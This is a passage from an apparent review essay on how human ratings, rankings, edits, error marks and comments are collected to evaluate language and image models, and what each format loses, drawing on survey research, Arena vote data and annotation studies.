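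These results show that forced choices can lead researchers to choose a poor judge, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers did not ask people which labels they would accept. They took the range of hidden shares from language models, although the paper's main point is that models and people handle doubtful cases differently. The simulation also used the same hidden share for every item in a task, so a harmless thank-you note was as likely to have a hidden second label as a borderline joke. For toxicity, the researchers chose comments that people had disagreed about. They also scored the judges on their select-all answers, so the loss might be smaller for someone who keeps asking a judge for a single label.

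### The same people, asked in two ways

There is some direct evidence that the form of the question matters to people. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies twice, once by rating each reply from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two replies and saying how much better one was. Two people judged each item. The researchers called an item ambiguous when the two scores were at least three points apart, and about 10% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous.

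The items that caused trouble in the two formats overlapped by only about a quarter, which suggests that the ambiguity did not come mainly from the items themselves. Even the same annotator's ratings and direct comparison implied the same preference only 60% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between different groups of workers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on task design than on the items. That may be too strong, because with only two raters per item, chance alone can make an item look ambiguous in one format and clear in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so their annotators had more room for interpretation than those in many studies.

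### Judges that look good because people are unsure

In an earlier paper, *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) raised a related problem with how researchers validate judges. They grouped items by how much people agreed on them and measured the judge's performance on each group separately. The table shows their results for Claude 3 Sonnet on a task with five human labels per item, in which raters say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha.

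| Items | Share of items | Agreement among people | Agreement between the judge and the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| All five people agree | 60% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Four of five agree | 24% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Fewer agree | 14% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Over all items, the judge seems to match the majority slightly better than people match each other, but only because it does so on items that people found uncertain. On unanimous items, where the right answer is clearest, it does worse than people.

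The pattern results partly from the method. Agreement among people on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition, so no judge could beat it, and comparing two majorities gives steadier results than comparing individuals. The more useful finding is that the judge contradicted all five people on about 10% of the unanimous items, and on 20% of those in a similar dataset.

Elangovan and colleagues also show that random labels can seem to agree well with people on uncertain items. When two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, a coin flip always matches one of them, so on that item it agrees with people more than they agree with each other.

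They recommend reporting results separately for certain and uncertain items, and they propose a measure that doesn't need a gold label. It groups items by their median human rating, then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the distributions of human and judge ratings in each group. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Looking at the distributions can also reveal faults that don't show in a single figure. When Mistral Large rated the coherence of summaries, it almost never gave a 5, although the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of them. Because the measure pools items, it can miss a few on which the judge is badly wrong, which is another reason to report the unanimous items separately.

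Guerdan and colleagues agree that a single gold label hides too much, but they argue that the spread of forced choices can also mislead. Elangovan and colleagues' method would treat groups A and B from the earlier example as equally uncertain, and a judge that said "toxic" half the time would match both. Even a unanimous item can look certain when it isn't, if every rater accepts both labels but leans towards "not toxic". Still, comparing spreads worked better than comparing majorities in Guerdan and colleagues' tests. The best such measure performed nearly as well as the response-set method until the hidden share reached about 20% to 30%, so it may be good enough for tasks with few doubtful items.

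Neither approach settles whose answers to use. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowd workers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd, although each panel's averages were reliable. Elangovan and colleagues used only the experts' ratings of the same summaries, so their results don't show how well the judge would have agreed with the crowd.

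### Better questions and their costs

The simplest remedy is to tell raters what to do when more than one answer fits. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a defined "maybe" option, or "tie" when raters compare two outputs. If "maybe" meant "both labels are reasonable", group A would split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", and everyone in group B would choose "maybe". An undefined "maybe" would help less, because some raters might choose it when they hadn't understood the comment. A rule such as "if in doubt, choose toxic" would also separate the groups, with 50% of group A and 100% of group B choosing "toxic", but it would give doubtful raters the same label as raters who were certain the comment was toxic.

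Clear instructions can save money by reducing the number of ratings needed. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three per item on an underspecified one. But writing such instructions is hard for qualities like helpfulness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's detailed rubric for detecting political bias, which lists problems for a judge to flag, such as asymmetric coverage. The rubric clarifies what "bias" means, but a judge still has to decide how uneven coverage must be to count as bias.

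When instructions can't remove the doubt, researchers can ask raters to select every answer that reasonably applies. With two or three options, this may be easier than choosing one. With more options, it takes longer because raters must consider each one, and researchers need more ratings per item. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so three ratings per item provide very little information about how common each set is. For this reason, Guerdan and colleagues reduced the five-point summary ratings to two categories in their tests. Their method also doesn't cover continuous scales, such as 0 to 100, or written feedback.

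Researchers who already have forced-choice ratings can correct them by asking raters, on a small sample, for both a single choice and every answer they find acceptable. They can then estimate how often a single choice hides a second acceptable answer and use that estimate to adjust the remaining ratings. In Guerdan and colleagues' tests, a sample of 100 to 200 paired answers worked almost as well as knowing the true relationship between the two kinds of answer. The simulated raters in those tests followed the same pattern on every item, which made the correction easier than it would be with real people, who may often leave out a second acceptable answer on borderline comments but almost never on obvious ones.

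## What can raters not say when every option is poor?

A rater who finds every option poor may be unable to report this, even though it is the most important thing they noticed. Having to pick one answer also loses information when a rater finds two acceptable.

Suppose the prompt is "a horse riding an astronaut", and four image models all draw an astronaut riding a horse. The rater sees that all four are wrong and knows that the horse should be on the astronaut's back, but the form only lets them rank the images from best to worst. Since all four images share the same fault, the rater ranks them by something that differs, such as lighting.

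A researcher then uses this ranking to validate two automatic metrics. One measures only lighting, and its Spearman correlation with the ranking is 1. The other checks who is riding whom and gives all four images a zero. Its correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the metric's scores, which is zero.

If we add a fifth image, a dim one in which the horse really is riding the astronaut, the rater ranks it first and the lighting metric ranks it last.

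| Metric | Spearman correlation, four wrong images | With the correct image added |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Who rides whom | undefined | 0.71 |

The rater has the same standards in both columns, but could not apply the most important one to the images in the first column.

### What the order leaves out

The ranking omits how good the images are, why one is better than another, where the fault lies and what the rater wanted instead.

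Even if many raters compare the four images in pairs, their votes don't show how good the images are in absolute terms. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model gives the images scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, so four superb images with the same differences between them would produce the same votes and the same scores. More raters would only make the estimated differences more precise.

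*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about reward models, which developers train on comparisons and then use to improve a language model. A reward model learns to score one response above another for the same prompt, but not whether either response is good. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore score the best-lit of several wrong pictures of a horse above a correct picture of a dog on a beach, made for a different prompt, and no comparison in its training data would contradict it. This is a problem for a developer who wants to show users only images that score above some threshold.

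The ranking also doesn't record why the rater chose that order. A rater who judged sharpness, or how handsome the horse was, instead of lighting could have produced the same ranking. A researcher who has measured lighting across many images can estimate its influence statistically, as Arena does with length and formatting, but must first suspect that lighting matters.

Knowing where the fault is matters more for an image that is correct except for a sixth finger on the astronaut's glove than for the horse, where the fault is in how the two figures are arranged. A low rank applies to the whole image, so a developer can't tell from it that most of the image was fine.

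Finally, the picture the rater had in mind isn't among the options. If a developer trains an image model on the ranking, the model may learn to draw better-lit astronauts on horses. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a model may learn only coarse preferences from comparisons if the rejected responses are all obviously bad. The horse images are a harder case because the preferred image has the same fault as the rejected ones, so the model can't learn from the comparison who should be riding whom.

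### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

A rating from 1 to 5 records some information about absolute quality. If the rater gives all four images a 1 for matching the prompt, the researcher learns that they are all poor. But a picture of a teapot would also get a 1, and so might a picture in which the horse has one leg over the astronaut's shoulder. A model could make real progress towards the right picture and still get a 1. A rater who feels that the images should get different scores may also give the best-lit one a 2, so that lighting again affects the score.

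The wording of the scale also affects the level of the ratings. A rater following TIFA's element-counting guidelines would find a horse, an astronaut and some riding, and might give the image a 3 or 4. Another rater could notice the same fault, decide that it ruins the picture and give it a 1.

### How much information an answer can carry

A researcher can learn at most log₂ n bits from one answer to a closed-form question with n possible answers. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

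| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice between two outputs | 2 | 1 |
| Choice between two outputs, with "tie" and "both are bad" | 4 | 2 |
| One rating from 1 to 5 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Order of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 |
| One marked square on a 16-by-16 grid | 256 | 8 |

A written comment has no fixed list of answers. If it picks out one of 1,000 equally likely faults, it carries about 10 bits.

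Real answers carry less information than the maximum because raters give some answers more often than others. Four separate ratings could carry up to 9.3 bits, twice as much as one ranking of the same four images. But if nine ratings in ten are a 1 and the rest are a 2, each rating carries only 0.47 bits, and the four together carry 1.9. Careless answers reduce the useful information further.

The number of bits also doesn't measure relevance. The ranking of the horse images can carry its full 4.6 bits even if raters judged only the lighting. Asking "Is the horse on top?" would yield at most one bit per image, but the answers would show whether the model had followed the prompt.

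### Open and closed questions in surveys

Survey researchers have studied for decades what happens when a list leaves out the answer people would have given. In 1979, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published an experiment in which they asked people what they would most prefer in a job. Some respondents chose from a card with five options, and others answered in their own words. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, give the results:

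| Option on the card | Chose it from the card | Gave a comparable answer in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Important work, feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | somewhat lower |
| None of these | about 1% | nearly 60% |

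People who answered freely often mentioned things that weren't on the card, such as pleasant work (15.4%), working conditions (14.9%) and liking the job (17.0%). Yet almost everyone who saw the card picked something from it. A researcher who saw only the closed answers could not have told that the list was missing anything, just as someone who sees only a complete set of rankings cannot tell that all the horses are in the wrong place.

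To test whether the first list was simply a bad one, Schuman and Presser wrote a new list based on the free answers and ran the experiment twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the free answers.

The form of the question also affected comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, among people who chose from the card, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement, but the free answers showed no such difference.

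This doesn't prove that the free answers were better. Someone may care about accomplishment but not think of it until they see it on a card. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that answers to a well-constructed closed question are sometimes more valid. Effortmark's *Book review* quotes Schuman and Presser as saying their results "fail to provide strong support for the superiority of open questions". The horse example is clearer than the job question because the prompt specifies who should be riding, so the rater doesn't have to work out a preference.

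Schuman and Presser recommended comparing open and closed versions of any new question about values or problems. Someone evaluating images could do the same on a small scale by letting 20 raters comment freely and then turning the common complaints, probably including "the wrong one is riding," into options.

Another approach is to let people add options. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes a project with the New York City Mayor's Office, which wanted ideas for a greener city. Respondents compared ideas in pairs, starting with 25 from the office, and could submit their own at any point. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and submitted 464 ideas. Eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas came from respondents.

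Participants' ideas were not necessarily better on average, since two of the office's 25 ideas (8%) reached the top ten, compared with eight of the participants' 464 (under 2%). But the office's original list had missed most of the best ideas, and more votes on those 25 would not have revealed them. Suggesting a policy takes only a sentence, but few raters could supply a finished picture of a horse riding an astronaut.

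### Letting people decline to choose

People often answer a question just because someone asked it. In a study that Kalton and Schuman describe, 30% of respondents gave an opinion on proposed laws that few of them could have heard of. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, the share fell to 10% or less. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that raters were satisfied if they had no obvious way to complain.

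An option to decline can change people's choices even if nobody uses it. Parker and Schrift (2011) report in *Rejectable Choice Sets* that it leads shoppers to ask which products, if any, meet their minimum needs, as well as which is best. Shoppers then examine products one at a time and give more weight to features close to the minimum they would accept. For the horse prompt, a "none of these" button might lead the rater to check each image against the prompt before comparing the lighting.

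Dhar and Simonson found in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003) that adding a no-choice option takes more customers from compromise options than from other products. People tend to pick compromise options when they are unsure and have to pick something. A bland image that is competent in every respect might therefore win many forced comparisons but lose much of its lead once raters can reject both images. Researchers can't recover the forced-choice results by deleting the "neither" answers, because the people who still choose may not be typical.

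A refusal to choose can also be ambiguous. Dhar (1997) found that people put off choosing more often when the options are similarly attractive, so "neither" may mean "I can't decide" rather than "both are bad". Separate buttons for the two answers reduce this confusion.

### How leaderboards count "both are bad"

Arena's voters often choose "tie" or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that 18.7% of 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad".

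Rating formulas usually discard the difference between a tie and "both are bad". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site's Bradley–Terry fit counts a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* treats "both are bad" the same way in its own model ratings.

Suppose model X wins 40 votes against model Y and loses 20, and another 40 voters say that both are bad. If the analyst counts each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, X has 60 wins out of 100 and leads by 70 points on Arena's scale. If the analyst drops those votes, X has 40 wins out of 60 and leads by 120 points. Neither lead would change if those 40 voters had found both answers excellent instead.

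Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a draw means that two models are equally good. They used 106,000 Arena contests between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 between models that take images as input. They went through the contests in each set in order, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this with four rating systems, each with and without updates after draws.

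Ignoring draws improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system (given as 1% to 3% in the paper's abstract). For example, the accuracy of Elo, the chess rating system, rose from 43.9% to 45.0% on the search contests. Draws were still among the outcomes to predict. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

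Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 text queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. A draw therefore seems to depend more on the question than on whether the models are equally strong. For example, two models that both know the capital of France can tie on that question even if one is much better at other tasks.

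The study codes every contest as a win, a loss or a draw and does not report "both are bad" votes separately. Draws make up roughly 30% to 40% of its data. In the earlier log, ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7%, so the study probably counts both as draws.

Pooling ordinary ties with "both are bad" votes could hide a pattern. Easy questions should produce more ordinary ties, because both models succeed, and hard ones should produce more "both are bad" votes, because both fail. These effects could cancel out on harder queries, which might explain why Tang and colleagues found no clear change in the rate of draws there. The log offers some support for this. Among votes on models whose versions didn't change, "both are bad" made up 14.7% on easy, single-turn English prompts and 17.2% on all English prompts. Dropping every draw may well improve predictions of the next winner,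 but it also discards the only votes that contain information about the responses' absolute quality.

### Using the vote to set a zero point

A rating formula can instead treat "both are bad" as a separate outcome. In the "grounded" model of Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, each contest includes an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero. If the real models have scores s₁ and s₂, then

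P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

Adding a constant to both scores now changes the prediction. The table shows two equally good models, with the formula set so that ordinary ties never occur.

| Score of both models | Bradley–Terry: first wins | Grounded model: first wins | Grounded model: both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 11% | 79% |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 47% | 6% |

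Frick and colleagues train a language model to estimate these scores separately for each prompt. With enough votes on similar prompts, their method could in principle show that every model scores low on the prompt "a horse riding an astronaut", even if one model wins most of the contests.

The zero point depends on what voters will accept, and that changes over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examined 1.26 million votes comparing fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Votes from the same network address also became harsher, so newcomers with higher standards can't fully explain the rise. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger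 model's share showed no trend during 2024.

Harder questions may account for part of the rise. The study controlled for language, topic and several measures of difficulty, but the log doesn't contain the prompts themselves.

This drift can hide progress if only the rejection rate is tracked. Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet by the study's estimate, an average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

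Keeping some unchanged models in the contests largely solves this problem. The researchers estimated the monthly drift from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They recommend asking raters for a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable.

Forced choice is worth keeping because letting raters call both texts poor can hide which one is worse. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) compared trained text generators with four programs that produce nonsense, one of which just prints the 400 most common word fragments in order. Four language models judged the texts in pairs. One judge, MiniMax-M3, often called both texts poor, which counted as a tie. It may have been right, but its judgments barely separated bad writing from gibberish. They gave the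 trained generators Elo scores of 1,478 to 1,532 and the nonsense programs 1,469 to 1,503. Another judge, Nemotron, gave the trained generators at least 1,447 and the nonsense programs at most 1,294.

### When closed-form answers are enough

For many evaluations, an extra button or a better scale may be enough. A "none of these matches the prompt" button would have caught the problem with the horse images with one click. A scale whose lowest point reads "doesn't show the requested scene" would also have caught it, and Otani and colleagues found that specific labels make raters agree more. Researchers should try these remedies first. They let raters report how poor the options are, but raters can report why only if the researcher has thought of the reason beforehand. Even the second list in the job experiment missed 42% of the free answers.

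A ranking can also be enough when someone has to choose from the available options. A magazine that must print one of the four horse pictures tonight should probably print the best-lit one. If it can try another prompt or hire an illustrator, it needs to know that all four are wrong. Someone choosing between two chatbots can use a ranking, but a hospital deciding whether to use any chatbot needs to know how good the best one is. Researchers who average over hundreds of prompts have less to worry about if most prompts produce at least one good output, because those prompts let raters reward what matters.

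A more basic objection is that people may not be able to put what they know into words. Raters can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to explain why, which is a large part of the appeal of comparisons. Political scientists have similarly worried that open-ended survey questions may measure how articulate people are rather than what they think. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) found that almost everyone answered such questions, and that the few who did not answer seemed uninterested in the topic rather than unable to respond. In a later experiment, reported in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) concluded that, on balance, the answers do reflect people's important concerns.

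This evidence only partly answers the objection, because it concerns opinions about politics rather than faults in pictures. Some faults are also harder to describe than others. Most people would struggle to explain why the light looks better in one image than in another, so a ranking is a good way to collect that judgment. But anyone who notices that the wrong figure is riding can say so in a few words.

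Comments take more effort than votes. Neuert, Meitinger and colleagues (2021) note in *The Use of Open-ended Questions in Surveys* that open questions demand more thought from respondents, and that one of the main reasons researchers now use them less is that the answers are hard to analyse. Researchers could limit the extra work by asking for a comment only when a rater rejects every option, which happened in about one in six votes in the Arena log.

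## Do edits, error marks and comments recover what raters know?

Open-ended tasks recover much of what a rating or ranking leaves out. An edit shows what the output should have been, an error mark shows where it went wrong, and a comment can explain a choice. But these answers cost more to collect, and researchers lose part of the information again when they turn the answers into scores.

### Counting corrections

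The best-known way to score an edit comes from machine translation. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, start from an automatic score:

edit rate = number of edits / average number of words in the reference translations

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words. Every edit counts as one, and a program looks for the fewest edits that turn the machine's sentence into the closest reference.

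In their example, the reference reads "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times". The machine translation reads "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". The program moves "this week", replaces two words to turn "the Saudis" into "Saudi Arabia", and inserts "American". Dividing these four edits by the reference's 13 words gives an edit rate of 31%, although the translation is fluent and nearly right.

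The human-targeted version removes most of this unfairness. An editor makes as few changes as possible to the machine's sentence until it is fluent and means the same as the references. The program then counts the edits between the machine's sentence and the corrected one. Here the editor might add only "American", which gives a score of 1/13, or 8%. The program still divides by the length of the original references, so an editor can't lower the score by writing a long correction.

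Snover and colleagues tried this on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. The average edit rate fell from 49.6% to 33.5%, so about a third of the apparent errors were only differences from the references. The editors worked from four reference translations, so they didn't need to know Arabic. They took 3 to 7 minutes per sentence.

The human-targeted scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the average of two judges' ratings, while the judges' correlation with each other was 0.48. This comparison gives the human-targeted scores an advantage, because the average of two judges' ratings is less noisy than either judge's ratings alone. Their correlations with the individual judges were 0.51 and 0.58, still slightly higher than the correlation between the judges.

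Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016), in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, objected that this evidence came from one language pair and from one very good and one poor system, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They repeated the test on nine language pairs and 131 systems, with at least 15 ratings per translation. The correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 and were below 0.6 for three pairs. The edits and ratings may have disagreed partly because the raters judged only meaning, while the editors also corrected grammar.

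Using the corrected output as the reference still helped a great deal. With ordinary references, the edit rate's correlation with the ratings was only 0.04 to 0.51. The counting method mattered less. When Graham and colleagues used BLEU to compare each output with its correction, the result differed significantly for only two of the nine pairs. They also ranked programs that predict translation quality, and got different rankings when they used edit scores as gold labels than when they used ratings.

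Edit scores and ratings can also disagree because a small edit may fix a serious error. Suppose the correct sentence is "Do not take this medicine with alcohol". A translation that omits "not" needs one edit and scores 14%. "Do not to take this medicines with the alcohol" needs three and scores 43%, although following it would harm nobody. MQM avoids this by weighting errors by severity, so the missing "not" would incur a penalty of 5 points as a major error and the three minor errors 1 point each.

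### Editing against rating

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) compared edits with ratings on computer-written news summaries. Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 3 for fluency, redundancy and overall quality. If they found it lacking in any way, they then had to improve it as much as they could.

| | Overall rating | Edits |
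|---|---|---|
| Annotator variance | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Variance between summaries | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Annotator variance relative to variance between summaries | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Approximate cost per summary | $0.15 | $0.40 |

Ratings and edit scores use different scales, so the first row isn't a fair comparison. The third row corrects for this. Workers' ratings of the same summary varied as much as the summaries themselves did, whereas their edits varied only about a third as much.

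Researchers can also reduce the noise in ratings by averaging more of them. About 2.8 ratings per summary would bring the ratio down from 1.00 to 0.36, at a cost of $0.42, so the lower variance alone doesn't make edits better value. This calculation probably underestimates the number of ratings needed, because the same workers did both tasks and Chaganty and colleagues found that requiring edits also made the ratings more consistent. Edits also give researchers a corrected text for the same money.

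Requiring edits also reduced spam. Attention checks had worked badly for the ratings because even honest workers disagreed about the check items. Careless workers could click a plausible rating, but in 2018 they couldn't easily write a plausible correction, as they now could with a chatbot.

Chaganty and colleagues also asked workers to highlight the language errors behind their ratings, but the workers couldn't locate them reliably. One summary began "The monkey took a bottle of a water bottle". This is clearly wrong, but it is hard to say which words are the error because several different cuts would fix it. But in a separate question-answering task, workers highlighted the passage that supported or contradicted an answer, and this substantially improved the quality of their judgments at no extra cost.

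The summary experiment covered only the quality of the language. A summary that misreported the news in good English would have needed no edits.

### What an edit leaves out

An edited text shows the nearest acceptable version of a draft, which may be far from what the editor would have written from scratch. A dull story without errors needs no corrections, so it would get a perfect edit score.

Editors also differ in skill and habits. In Snover and colleagues' study, the four editors' average edit rates ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%, though they didn't all correct the same sentences. More experienced editors in a pilot study found shorter corrections, which cut the automatic edit rate by half, compared with a third in the main study.

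Editors may rewrite most of a text if they aren't pressed to keep changes small. Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced editors improve answers from ten language models for *Beemo*, a test of programs that detect machine-written text. The guidelines suggested changing 20% to 40% of each answer, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Some said that rewriting a whole section often worked better than repairing it. A high percentage of changed text could mean that the draft was bad or that the editor preferred a different style.

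Editors could skip answers that needed either no changes or major work, and Artemova and colleagues discarded both kinds. The remaining 2,187 edited answers can't show how often a model fails completely, and neither can a ranking of four bad images.

An edit doesn't record the editor's reason either. Artemova and colleagues surveyed their editors, who named invented facts, repetitive vocabulary and too much explanation among the common faults. But the edited text doesn't show whether an editor deleted a sentence because it was false or because it was dull.

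### Marking faults in images

Most raters can point to what is wrong with a picture, even though few could repaint it. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had 27 trained annotators mark the faults in about 18,000 generated images. The annotators clicked on each faulty spot, and each click covered a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. They also clicked on the words in the prompt that didn't match the image, then gave four ratings from 1 to 5. If the prompt asked for a horse riding an astronaut and the image showed an astronaut riding a horse, an annotator could click on the two figures and on the word "riding".

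Three annotators marked each image. Liang and colleagues averaged the ratings, took a majority vote on each word, and averaged the discs into a heat map, which is brightest where all three annotators clicked. The work took about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per annotator per image. The yes-or-no judgments in *Progressive Seed Pruning* took about 15 seconds each.

The marks have their own biases. Annotators marked more faces and hands than they needed to, perhaps because people naturally look at them. Missing objects are also hard to mark, because annotators have nowhere in the image to click. The guidelines told them to click only on the word for the missing object, but Liang and colleagues still found such cases ambiguous.

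Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether marking flaws makes people agree more. Six professional annotators judged the same images by several methods. In one test, they either rated the visual flaws or painted over them with a digital brush. When they painted, the score was the share of the image they covered. In another test, they judged lettering. "Extreme disagreement" means that two annotators' scores for an image differed by at least 40% of the scale.

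| Quality | Method | Agreement (alpha) | Images with extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 | 62.2% |
| Visual flaws | Brushing | 0.82 | 0% |
| Lettering | Right or wrong | 0.63 | 28.75% |
| Lettering | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.81 | 18.75% |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 | 3.9% |

The 0% for brushing is less impressive than it looks, because to disagree that much, one annotator would have to paint 40 percentage points more of the image than another, and most flaws are far too small for that. Sheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *AGIDefect-4K*, a collection of flawed images, that more than 85% of the flawed regions covered less than 5% of the image.

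The agreement of 0.82 is stronger evidence, but it measures only how much area people painted. Two annotators who painted equally large patches in opposite corners would count as agreeing perfectly. The painted area also doesn't show how bad a flaw is, so annotators can agree about the area and still disagree about the image's quality. A sixth finger can ruin a portrait, even though it covers far fewer pixels than a slightly blurred background that may not matter.

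Word-by-word marking suits lettering better, because the errors can be counted. Annotators mark each expected word as right or wrong and flag any gap that contains extra text. The score is the number of correct words minus the number of flagged gaps, divided by the number of expected words, with a minimum of zero. If a sign should read "Fresh bread every day" and has one misspelled word and one extra word, it scores (3 − 1) / 4, or 50%. A developer can also see which word went wrong.

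Marking can't supply knowledge that a rater lacks. When the annotators were asked whether an image showed a particular landmark, artistic style or named character, they answered "unsure" 63% of the time. With three reference pictures beside the image, that fell to 2.5%.

### What researchers have built from the marks

Liang and colleagues trained a model to predict their annotators' marks and ratings. It predicted the ratings much better than it identified the words annotators had marked as wrong, finding only about a third of them. They then used its predicted ratings to choose training images for Muse, an image generator. In blind comparisons on 100 prompts, people preferred the retrained Muse 52% of the time and the original 17%.

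That gain came from the ratings, so it isn't evidence that the marks helped. Liang and colleagues used the predicted heat maps to select and repaint faulty regions, but they showed only example results.

Later work uses the maps more directly. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a newer model, *ImageDoctor*, on the same annotations. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with people's, compared with 0.59 for the best earlier model. They then trained an image generator to score well with ImageDoctor, using the maps to penalise faulty regions more than good ones. The generator improved more with the maps than with ImageDoctor's ratings alone, which is better evidence that location adds something useful. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) also retrains image generators using maps of problem regions, to remove flaws and unwanted sexual content without disturbing the rest of the picture.

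More detailed feedback doesn't always help. *RPO* (2025) found, contrary to expectation, that GPT-4o wrote better instructions for correcting images when it didn't critique the image first. The critiques tested were the model's own, so people's comments might have been more useful.

### Merging marks and descriptions

Majority voting on error marks can discard a real flaw that only one careful rater noticed. Under Liang and colleagues' rule, a wrong word that only one of three annotators clicked counts as correct.

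Several datasets from 2026 are therefore designed to keep every real finding. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (2026), each annotator sees the earlier marks and adds whatever is missing. This finds more flaws, but the annotators no longer work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a flaw is real. The protocol partly makes up for this by having three people separately grade each mark as a clear flaw, a doubtful one or no flaw.

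Sheng and colleagues combined independent marks instead. At least three annotators outlined the flaws in each of 3,000 images, described them in words and rated the image. Panels of three experts threw out unreasonable marks and kept all the area that the remaining marks covered. GPT-4 then merged the written descriptions into one.

Merging text in this way is convenient, but part of the "human" answer then comes from a language model. The same is true of GenBlemish-27K, which *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation* (2026) introduces. It contains 27,507 marked flaws in 6,025 images. Annotators wrote a brief note on each flaw, a language model expanded and refined the notes, and a majority vote and expert checks determined the final version.

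The risk grows when another language model uses the merged text as an answer key. Sheng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade other models' descriptions against text GPT-4 had merged, so a model that writes like GPT-4 might have an advantage. The best general model in their test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.49 on the simpler question of whether an image had a flaw, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the others scored between 0.23 and 0.38. Those scores are hard to interpret because reversing the models' answers would have beaten guessing.

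Another option is to turn the open answers back into closed questions. For *SalArt-VQA* (2026), annotators named each flaw, described where it was, drew a box around it and wrote down the evidence. They also wrote plausible wrong answers so that the benchmark could test models with multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of these" option. These questions are easy to score, but they test only the flaws that annotators recorded.

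### Written and spoken comments

A comment can give the reason that an edit or a mark leaves out, if the rater writes one. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts from four language models. Each group of five used a different method: rating texts from 1 to 5, comparing them in pairs, choosing the best and worst of four, or saying whether a text met each criterion. Everyone could also type comments, and spoke to a researcher during the task and in an interview afterwards.

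Participants used the comment box irregularly, often only after a researcher reminded them that they could write down what they had just said. Popp and colleagues conclude that spoken feedback gives deeper insight. But the researcher's presence may have widened the gap between spoken and written feedback, since people had less reason to type what they had already said aloud.

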